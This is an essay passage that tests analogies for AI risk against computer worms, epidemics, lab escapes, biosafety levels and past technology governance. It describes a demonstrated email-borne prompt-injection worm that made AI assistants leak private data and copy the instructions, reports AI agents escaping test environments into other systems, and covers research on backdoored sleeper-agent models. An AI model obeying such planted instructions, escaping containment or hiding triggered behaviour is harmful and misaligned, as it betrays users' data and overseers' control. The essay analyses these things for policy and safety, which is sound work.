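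The worm still spread with K at 0.7, because K is a rate per hour, not a reproduction number. A machine that infects 0.7 others per hour and runs for ten hours infects seven. Owners would have had to clean each machine within about 86 minutes to bring the reproduction number below one.

An earlier version of Code Red shows how much the equation depends on its assumptions. Because of a mistake in its random number generator, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses and kept trying machines that other copies had already reached. That version spread at a steady pace and never infected many machines. Someone who knew only that the program copied itself would have wrongly predicted exponential growth.

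Slammer, a worm from January 2003, was much faster. At first it doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Although the worm did nothing except copy itself, it caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures. The epidemic model fitted its growth extremely well until the worm had used up so much network capacity that its copies got in each other's way (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). This slowed its growth after about three minutes, and the model's equation doesn't account for it.

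At that early speed, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. If machines ran for an hour before anyone cleaned them, the reproduction number would be about 290 and the immunity threshold 99.7 percent. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but far too few owners had installed it. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms have to be automatic.

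The analogy with disease therefore supports some remedies better than others. Patching machines before a worm arrives works like vaccination. Finding and isolating the sick works against a disease that takes days to pass from one person to the next, but people are too slow to find and isolate machines infected by the Slammer worm. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues proposed a "Center for Disease Control" for worms, but they already expected some worms to be too fast for people to stop.

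### When one exposure is not enough

Both worms needed only one contact to infect a machine. People are often slower to take up a new behavior, and this changes which networks spread it best.

The sociologist Damon Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* with 1,528 people who had joined an online health community. He gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In half of the networks, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies too. In the other half, everyone had the same number of buddies, but the links were random. Centola started the spread with one person in each network. Whenever a participant registered for a health forum, their buddies got an email about it.

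A disease would spread faster through the random networks, because its carriers would waste fewer contacts on people who had already been exposed. But the forum spread more than four times as fast through the clustered networks, where it reached 54 percent of people on average, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third helped a little more. In a cluster, several of a person's buddies often registered, so that person received several emails.

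Centola randomly assigned people to six pairs of networks, so the difference almost certainly comes from the pattern of links. But the networks had at most 144 members, and a health forum is more useful when your buddies are on it. The experiment shows that the infection model can be wrong about how behavior spreads, but it doesn't show that all behavior spreads as it did here.

### What passes between AI agents

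Misinformation resembles a disease only in part. One message is enough for someone to hear a rumor, and Centola groups information with disease, but believing the rumor or acting on it may take more than one message. In a 2011 study of Twitter, Daniel Romero, Brendan Meeder and Jon Kleinberg found that repeated exposure mattered more for politically controversial hashtags than for conversational ones. A policy that cuts the links between distant groups might therefore delay a rumor's arrival in new groups but do little about a belief that close-knit groups keep reinforcing.

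Malicious instructions passing between AI agents are more like computer worms. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a demonstration in which an email carried hidden instructions for AI email assistants. Reading that one email could be enough to make an assistant leak private data and copy the instructions exactly into its own emails.

The epidemic formulas then seem to show how good a filter has to be. As Britton and colleagues explain, a vaccine that blocks a share E of infections has to reach (1 − 1/R)/E of the population to prevent an epidemic. If R is 3, a filter that stops 80 percent of malicious instructions would have to protect 83 percent of agents. A filter that stops only 60 percent would fail even if every agent used it, because each case would still cause an average of 1.2 more.

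But this use of the formula assumes that the filter's failures are independent, as when a vaccine protects one person and not the next. If all the agents run the same filter on the same model, an instruction that gets past one of them will probably get past the others. The 80 percent filter would then stop four out of five attacks completely, and the fifth would spread as if there were no filter. This matters to anyone using the vaccination threshold as a safety target for AI agents. Using several different filters would make the failures more independent.

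An honest mistake may need one exposure or several to spread between agents. An agent that accepts whatever another agent reports needs only one, while an agent that asks for confirmation needs several, like the people in Centola's experiment. The second agent can still be fooled if the agents that confirm the mistake all got it from the same source. It therefore helps to make agents check independent sources and count two reports from the same source as one.

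### Growth that feeds on itself

Epidemics, nuclear chain reactions and AI that improves AI are formally analogous. In each, one step causes the next, and the result depends mostly on how large each step is compared with the one before. In a chain reaction, a splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In AI, a better model might help researchers build a still better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

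The most useful lesson from the comparison is that small differences in the growth factor, which are hard to see from one step to the next, can lead to very different outcomes. An amount multiplied by 1.05 at each step grows to about 11 times its original size in 50 steps, while an amount multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to about 0.08 of its original size.

Even with a factor below one, AI could speed up its own development a great deal without causing an explosion. If each improvement in AI leads to another that is 0.95 times as large, the improvements eventually add up to 20 times the first one.

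| | One step | What lowers the factor | How people measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | One person infects others | Immunity, fewer contacts | Case counts and surveys |
| Chain reaction | Neutrons from one round of fission cause the next | Control rods, fuel that heats up or flies apart | Instruments that count neutrons |
| AI improving AI | A better model helps to build its successor | Perhaps scarce chips, or ideas that get harder to find | No agreed method |

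The growth equation shared by epidemics, nuclear chain reactions and AI self-improvement doesn't determine the growth factor for AI. Epidemiologists can't work out the reproduction number of measles from the properties of uranium, and nobody can work out the rate of AI self-improvement from either. The equation also leaves out how long each step takes. A factor of 1.05 produces much faster growth if each step takes a day than if it takes a year.

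In December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time and compared the neutron count with his predictions. They could carefully approach a multiplication factor of one, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, because they could measure how close they were. AI companies don't have a comparable measurement, though some are looking for one.

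### Evidence on the factor for AI

The factor would be above one if each improvement in AI research ability led to a larger one in the next round. None of the companies has published this factor, so the evidence is indirect.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He had also said that agents now control part of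 the company's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model, but that full self-improvement was still far away (Faisal, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, 2026).

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because AI can contribute a lot to the next model while the factor stays below one. The October report is the better evidence because it compares progress over time, while a company head explaining a run of new products has reason to make the method sound powerful.

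The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

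In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) suggests an ordinary cause for that bend. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. That would produce a steep fall for a while, even if AI had contributed nothing. The explanation fits the timing well, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. Someone who already has an epidemic in mind will easily see the bend as the start of an explosion instead.

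Other measures are mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Two broader indexes of what models can do don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) reported clear accelerations in mathematics and in the discovery of security flaws. It found none yet in public records of how efficiently people can train small models, the closest of the three measures to AI improving AI. AI had contributed to some of those records. The paper called the lack of acceleration puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in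 January that a simple model beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost.

One way to tell a feedback loop from a single boost is to check whether progress keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each then held steady at the new pace. He suggests that both companies got the same one-time gain, at different times, from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good answers. If he is right, there has been no feedback loop so far. But the few months of data since early 2026 can't rule one out, particularly as AI now does more of the research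 than it did when either company sped up.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using loss somewhat as Fermi used his neutron counter. AI companies would agree on loss limits and not cross one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve. One drawback he described is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their coding and scientific problem solving, so a company could stay under a loss limit while its models became much better at AI research.

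### Escapes from laboratories

People who compare AI with pathogens often have a laboratory accident in mind. In 1978, for example, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus got out of a laboratory in her building. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and one of them infected her mother, who died.

These cases suggest that containment can fail even where trained people know the danger and would be among the first to suffer. This conclusion is worth applying to AI because it depends on human error and faulty equipment, and AI companies have both. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other systems, including in a July breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure (linked in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay 2026).

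The conclusion that one escape could cause a global disaster is harder to carry over from epidemics to AI. An escaped virus can spread wherever there are people, but a copy of a frontier model needs powerful computers, whose owners can switch them off if they notice it. Anyone who argues from smallpox to AI has to show that the model could get computing power and keep it, which depends on the model's abilities and on computer security.

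In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics thought the altered virus was too dangerous to make. The American government stopped funding some work of this kind, known as gain-of-function research, from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules.

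AI researchers also create dangerous traits on purpose to study them. In 2024, a team at Anthropic trained models to behave well until they saw a trigger and then to write insecure code, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. Critics opposed the flu experiments because the altered virus might start a pandemic by itself. A small model with a planted flaw can't do anything comparable, so the analogy doesn't justify a ban on such experiments in general. The analogy is more persuasive for the most capable models, and for publishing methods that would help others build a dangerous one.

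### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels, a system that grew partly out of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets. The system is meant to ensure that precautions match the danger and are in place before work begins.

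Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on this system when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ASL-1 was for systems without a meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. The company promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

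Matching precautions to danger is a sound principle in both biology and AI, but biologists usually know which microbe they will be working with. AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Developers who set precautions the way biologists do therefore have to predict the next model's abilities or prepare for worse than they expect.

Containment also fits only part of what Anthropic does. ASL-3 includes security measures against theft of the model, which resemble the locks and airtight rooms of a laboratory. But it also includes measures to stop customers from misusing the model, and level 4 laboratories don't have customers who use their pathogens. A company that sells access to a model can't rely on keeping it inside, so it needs filters, monitoring and a way to cut off users. Banks and telephone companies may be better guides for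 these measures.

Another difference is who sets the rules. In the United States, two government health agencies write the biosafety manual, and legally binding rules cover the most dangerous germs. A laboratory with a broken air filter has to stop its Ebola work even if a rival laboratory continues. Anthropic wrote its own levels and can rewrite them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so the levels can still describe the safeguards a model should have, but they no longer oblige the company to wait until those safeguards are in place. Critics cited that decision nine months later in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

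### Manheim and Byrnes on biorisk

David Manheim, who works on both biological and AI risks, thinks that comparisons of this kind do more harm than good. Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, gives three main differences:

- What the danger can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which evolution has equipped with defenses. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, markets and politics, few of which are known to be robust.
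- What people can do about it. Health systems have long experience with epidemics, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Ways to limit the harm from AI are mostly theoretical.
- What standards exist. Doctors and laboratories know what to report and to whom, and researchers follow safety rules partly to protect themselves. AI had no comparable rules when he wrote, and many AI researchers opposed them.

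Commenters objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood. Manheim answered that biologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to test whether a vaccine works, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe before deploying it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that it makes no sense to ask whether the differences between two things are more compelling than the similarities. He and Manheim, for example, are extremely similar in their anatomy but probably quite different in their taste in movies. In his view, a difference matters only if it invalidates the particular point someone is using an analogy to make. He also thought that people can't explain AI without analogies, because listeners understand even a phrase like "runs on computer chips" by thinking of other things that run on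 chips.

Manheim replied that careful people can distinguish the similarities from the differences, but in his experience most people who use the comparison don't. He accepted specific statements, such as the claim that COVID-19 taught people to act early against exponential growth, but rejected the general claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are".

Byrnes is right about the logic, and his view fits what philosophers since Hesse have said about relevance. Applying it to Manheim's list shows that the differences there aren't all of the same kind. The wider range of targets comes from AI itself and undermines any plan that depends on defending one thing well. The lack of standards reflects what governments had done by then. It doesn't show that such standards would fail, and if anything it is a reason to write some. California has since begun requiring large AI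 developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

Manheim's complaint about how people use the comparison may also be right, but his only evidence is his own experience. The experiments on borrowed solutions make it plausible, because many students in them copied a plan even though the reason for it didn't apply. His advice to make the specific claim and leave out the general one has little downside, and Byrnes could accept it, since he welcomed the suggestion of a narrower title.

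### Would a small disaster bring strong rules?

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten governments into passing strong rules but not irreversible. COVID-19 is an obvious test of that hope. In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, concluded from the pandemic that institutions may fail to act on clear warnings about AI, as many had failed to learn from earlier outbreaks.

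COVID-19 wasn't small. Countries have reported more than seven million deaths from it, and the true number is certainly higher. Governments reacted strongly while it lasted, with lockdowns and with vaccines in under a year. But the question is what they did to prevent the next pandemic, and there the record is weak:

- In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics. Congress never funded most of it.
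- By that same month, at least 26 American states had passed laws that weakened the powers of public health officials.
- The members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving the organization, took no part. Countries still had to negotiate the part on sharing samples of pathogens before anyone could sign.
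- The American order on gain-of-function research also came in May 2025, and scientists still disagreed about whether the virus had come from a laboratory or from animals.

This is good evidence against the claim that a large enough disaster will reliably lead to strong rules. Some of the reaction was even against such rules, because many people came to resent how the emergency measures restricted everyone's daily life.

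Smaller outbreaks have sometimes prompted more reform than larger ones. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and helped bring about new international health regulations in 2005. MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The country then changed its law so laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 it was testing for COVID-19 on a large scale while the United States was still struggling to. South Koreans knew what had caused the MERS deaths and which agencies had failed, and the remedy required little of ordinary people.

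Rules for AI developers would also mostly burden a few companies rather than ordinary people, so a strong response to an AI accident is more likely than the response to COVID-19 suggests. But those companies have money and influence, and they can argue that the rules would help China. People may also dispute the accident's cause, and investigators might need months to establish it. South Korea's reforms after MERS are a reason to prepare for that by deciding before an accident who will investigate it and what records companies must keep.

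## What happened when earlier technologies were governed by analogy?

It is too early to check most analogies about AI against outcomes. But lawmakers, judges and scientists also used analogies to decide what to do about earlier technologies, and we know roughly what happened. In each of the four cases below, the borrowed policy succeeded or failed largely because of a feature that the people who drew the comparison had paid little attention to.

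### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. For much of the twentieth century, governments were almost the only users of advanced encryption, and American law classed encryption products as munitions. Companies needed a license under the arms export rules to sell them abroad. *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001) describes these rules as stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for other sensitive goods.

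The comparison with weapons became less apt after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Soon banks and online shops needed encryption, not just armies. But in the early 1990s, the US government refused most export licenses for products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 computers. At the same pace, a 56-bit key would have taken him about 26 years. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weaker export version too.

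In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two federal agencies would each store half of a copy of every key and release the halves for lawful wiretaps, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favorable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption and disable the part that let police decrypt their calls. The administration then promoted software versions of key escrow, in which private companies would hold the keys.

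Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the death blow for the chip. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people from government, industry and privacy groups, and concluded that key escrow failed mainly because software companies warned that foreign customers would not buy products if the US government held the keys. The government was still pursuing the policy in 1997, three years after Blaze's paper. Both accounts are probably right, since one is about the chip and the other about the whole policy. Jarvis and Martin's evidence is limited, though, because they had asked for 55 interviews and the people who agreed were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier. One of them, the former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that "nobody looked too closely" at whether the industry's warning was true.

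In court, opponents of the controls used a different analogy, that computer code is speech. The State Department had let an engineer named Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code, but not a disk with the same code. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed his case. In another case, a judge in California ruled that code is speech protected by the Constitution. These rulings seem to have mattered less than the companies did. An official who helped lead the administration's work on encryption told Jarvis and Martin that the administration never treated the cases as important in its policy papers.

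President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) then let companies export encryption products of any strength to private buyers abroad, and retail products to foreign governments too.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the RAND scientist Vermeer (2024) thinks that the export controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, perhaps the ones the government feared most, got it anyway. The controls also did lasting damage to security, because programmers had built the weak export version into common internet standards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using that version.

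Export controls on missiles work because missiles are physical objects that few countries can build. But anyone could copy encryption software, and programmers abroad could write their own. By 1993 an American industry group had counted 143 foreign encryption products, compared with 133 American ones. Anyone can copy a published AI model just as easily, so the encryption case is a good argument against relying on export controls once a model is public. It is a much weaker argument against controls on advanced chips, which are hard to make, or on a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

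### The internet as a frontier, a broadcaster and a publisher

In *AI is Like…*, Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on what early names for the internet implied. An "information superhighway" sounded like something the federal government would pay for and regulate, while "cyberspace" could sound like a new frontier. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow took the frontier idea literally and told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty there.

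He was wrong about that, because the cables, servers and companies were all on some country's territory. But the American government left a great deal to the people building the internet. As Vermeer recounts, it paid for much of the early network, handed the main part to private companies in 1995, and left technical standards to groups of engineers. One of these groups later refused a government request to make wiretapping easier. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case for letting the private sector lead. This hands-off approach was possible largely because hardly anyone in the early years saw the internet as a danger to life or national security. People have worried about such dangers from AI from the start, so anyone who recommends the same approach has to explain how it would deal with them.

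Congress treated the internet more like television. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and the government defended the law partly by citing cases about broadcasting. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). It had allowed stricter rules for broadcasters because of their long history of regulation, the shortage of frequencies, and the way broadcasts intrude on people at home. The Court found that none of these reasons applied online, and said the internet could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity".

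This is a good model for handling an analogy. The justices asked what had justified the rule for broadcasters and whether the same reasons applied to the internet, not whether a website looks more like a television program or a magazine.

The answer to such a question can change. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that when the Court decided *Reno* and a later case, age checks did not seem to be the least restrictive way to protect children. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes such laws, accuses the majority of sidestepping *Reno* by claiming that the internet has changed too much. Justice Elena Kagan also disputed that claim in her dissent.

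In 1991 a federal court likened the online service CompuServe to a library, which can't check every book, and found that it wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter. Four years later, a New York court held that a rival service, Prodigy, was a publisher because it screened and deleted offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating. In 1996 Congress removed this incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that an online service should not be treated as the publisher of what its users post.

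In the following decade, Maas notes, American courts tended to compare search engines to newspaper editorials, which gave companies an editor's freedom to choose what to show. A company could be treated as an editor when it ranked pages but not as a publisher when it hosted them, because these were different legal questions. If courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, Section 230 may protect its maker from liability. But the law protects companies from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot composes its own answers, which is a good reason to doubt that the protection applies.

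### Cyber conflict as Pearl Harbor and as nuclear war

The word "cyberspace" also affected military policy. According to Maas, the American armed forces described cyberspace for more than a decade as a domain of war like land, sea, air and space, which expanded their role in computer security and helped justify the creation of U.S. Cyber Command.

People used two older comparisons to imagine war in cyberspace. In October 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would cause physical destruction and kill people. The second comparison, with nuclear strategy, suggested deterrence as the remedy.

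In the decade after Panetta's speech, state hackers mostly stole information and caused disruption:

- In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.
- That December, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.
- In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Russia had aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.
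- When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, but its army relied on missiles and artillery.

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that cyberattacks are forms of espionage, sabotage and subversion, and that none until then had been an act of war.

Cyberattacks rarely have the clear trigger and known attacker that nuclear deterrence relies on. The theft of personnel files is too small a harm to start a war over, and tracing the thieves can take months. A state also can't demonstrate a cyberweapon the way it can test a bomb, because the target would then fix the flaw that the weapon exploits. In 2018 Cyber Command turned to "persistent engagement", opposing foreign hackers every day, often inside foreign networks, instead of waiting to retaliate.

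Deterrence may still have prevented the worst attacks. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence can work against some actors and some kinds of attack, especially when combined with good defenses and economic ties. No state killed large numbers of Americans by hacking in those years. The threat of retaliation could explain that, but so could the difficulty of such attacks or the lack of a motive.

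### Recombinant DNA as a dangerous germ

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. Berg later wrote that universities and companies all complied.

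In February 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They treated the altered organisms like dangerous germs, and matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For risky work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

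The restraint worked for several reasons. The field was small, and its members agreed that the risk was worth taking seriously. Most of them depended on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. The danger came from physical organisms that a laboratory could contain. Berg's committee asked only for a pause, and the meeting mostly kept to laboratory safety, avoiding harder questions about the ethics of genetic engineering.

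Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop and then keep to the agreement, which is remarkable. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevented harm, because the organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, and there might have been no disaster even without rules.

A later case in the same science went worse. After 2012, a precise editing tool called CRISPR made it practical to change the DNA of human embryos, and scientists again called for restraint. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Some other researchers had known of his plans and did not stop him. Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance, and points out that this time more groups had a stake, more money was involved, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety. "Failure" may be too harsh, since one man broke the rules and China sent him to prison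 for three years. But the case shows that a field that works with physical materials can still fail to restrain all its members.

AI researchers have tried to follow the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference at the same site that produced a list of principles for AI, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Vermeer observes that even many of the letter's signatories ignored it. The leading AI developers are companies that compete for customers and depend on private investment, so no agency can stop their work by withholding a grant. They also disagree about how serious the danger is. An AI pause would probably need a law, or at least a binding agreement among the few leading companies, and the 1975 conference offers little guidance on how to get either.

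### Which precedent fits AI?

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering to find out when the rules for each might suit AI. He uses four main features:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) |
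| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less and less | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He thinks the right precedent depends on the AI system. If a system is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on things that inspectors can monitor, an international body like those for nuclear technology may be suitable. If it poses little risk, governments can mostly leave it to private groups, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he recommends following the example of genetic engineering, with trusted institutions helping researchers agree on rules, and warns against repeating the fight over encryption. He also found in all four histories that rules last longer when governments, companies and researchers agree on what the rules are for.

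Sorting AI systems this way is much better than asking what AI as a whole resembles. But the advice for systems that are dangerous and easy to build doesn't follow from the table. If people can build them on ordinary computers, governments have no physical part to control, and in that respect the systems resemble encryption, not genetic engineering. They would also attract far more people than the small community that met at Asilomar. Vermeer seems to prefer the genetic precedent because it turned out better. Following that precedent may still be the best option available, but there is little reason to expect the same result.

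The right precedent for an AI capability can also change quickly. Training keeps getting cheaper, so a capability that resembles nuclear technology today in cost and physical control may be more like encryption within a few years. Rules based on the nuclear precedent would therefore need an end date or a plan for what replaces them.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

Many people find a fifth precedent, electricity, reassuring. It changed nearly everything, but slowly enough for people to adapt, and they never lost control of it. If AI is like electricity, there should be time to deal with its problems as they appear.

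The economic historian Paul David explained why American factories were slow to adopt electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first American power station for the public in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1900 and didn't supply half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Factories had several floors so that the machines could be near the engine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-story buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.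 But this required new buildings and engineers and managers who knew how to design them. An owner with a working steam factory had little reason to tear it down. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s. David attributed about half of the acceleration, statistically, to the spread of electric motors.

He was writing about computers, which in 1990 had not yet raised measured productivity much, and he warned against taking the comparison too literally. The mechanism still carries over. A general-purpose technology delivers its full benefits only after people reorganize their work around it, and that takes longer than inventing it.

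### "AI as Normal Technology" after twenty months

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can't go faster than people, organizations and laws change, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They recommend making society more resilient to AI's harms and oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands.

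The evidence since then is mixed. AI's abilities have grown much faster than the electric motor's ever did. The best score on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about how fast people put such abilities to use.

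Adoption has been fast too. Four years after ChatGPT's release, more than a billion people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor discounted numbers like this because trying a chatbot costs nothing, while a household that wanted electricity needed wiring. They cited a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of all working hours. Spending is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

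So far, the productivity figures look much as David's account would predict. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That increase was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the late 1940s.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The findings suggest that the gains get lost in the other steps of making software. Companies that speed up only the coding resemble the factory owners who bought a motor and kept the shafts, because somebody still has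 to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

However, low productivity growth can't show which side is right, because we would see it now whether AI will never matter much to the economy or companies are about to reorganize and gain a great deal. Any gains may come sooner than they did for factories, because a software company doesn't have to tear down a building to change how it works. In hospitals and courts, where laws and professional rules slow change, they may take as long.

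Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, a claim that is easier to check. At the time, teams of professional forecasters were well ahead of the best AI systems, by 20 points per question, in comparisons run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. By the summer of 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, which Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports as a statistical tie. The questions covered more than geopolitics, and a tie doesn't show that AI outperforms people, but the prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did.

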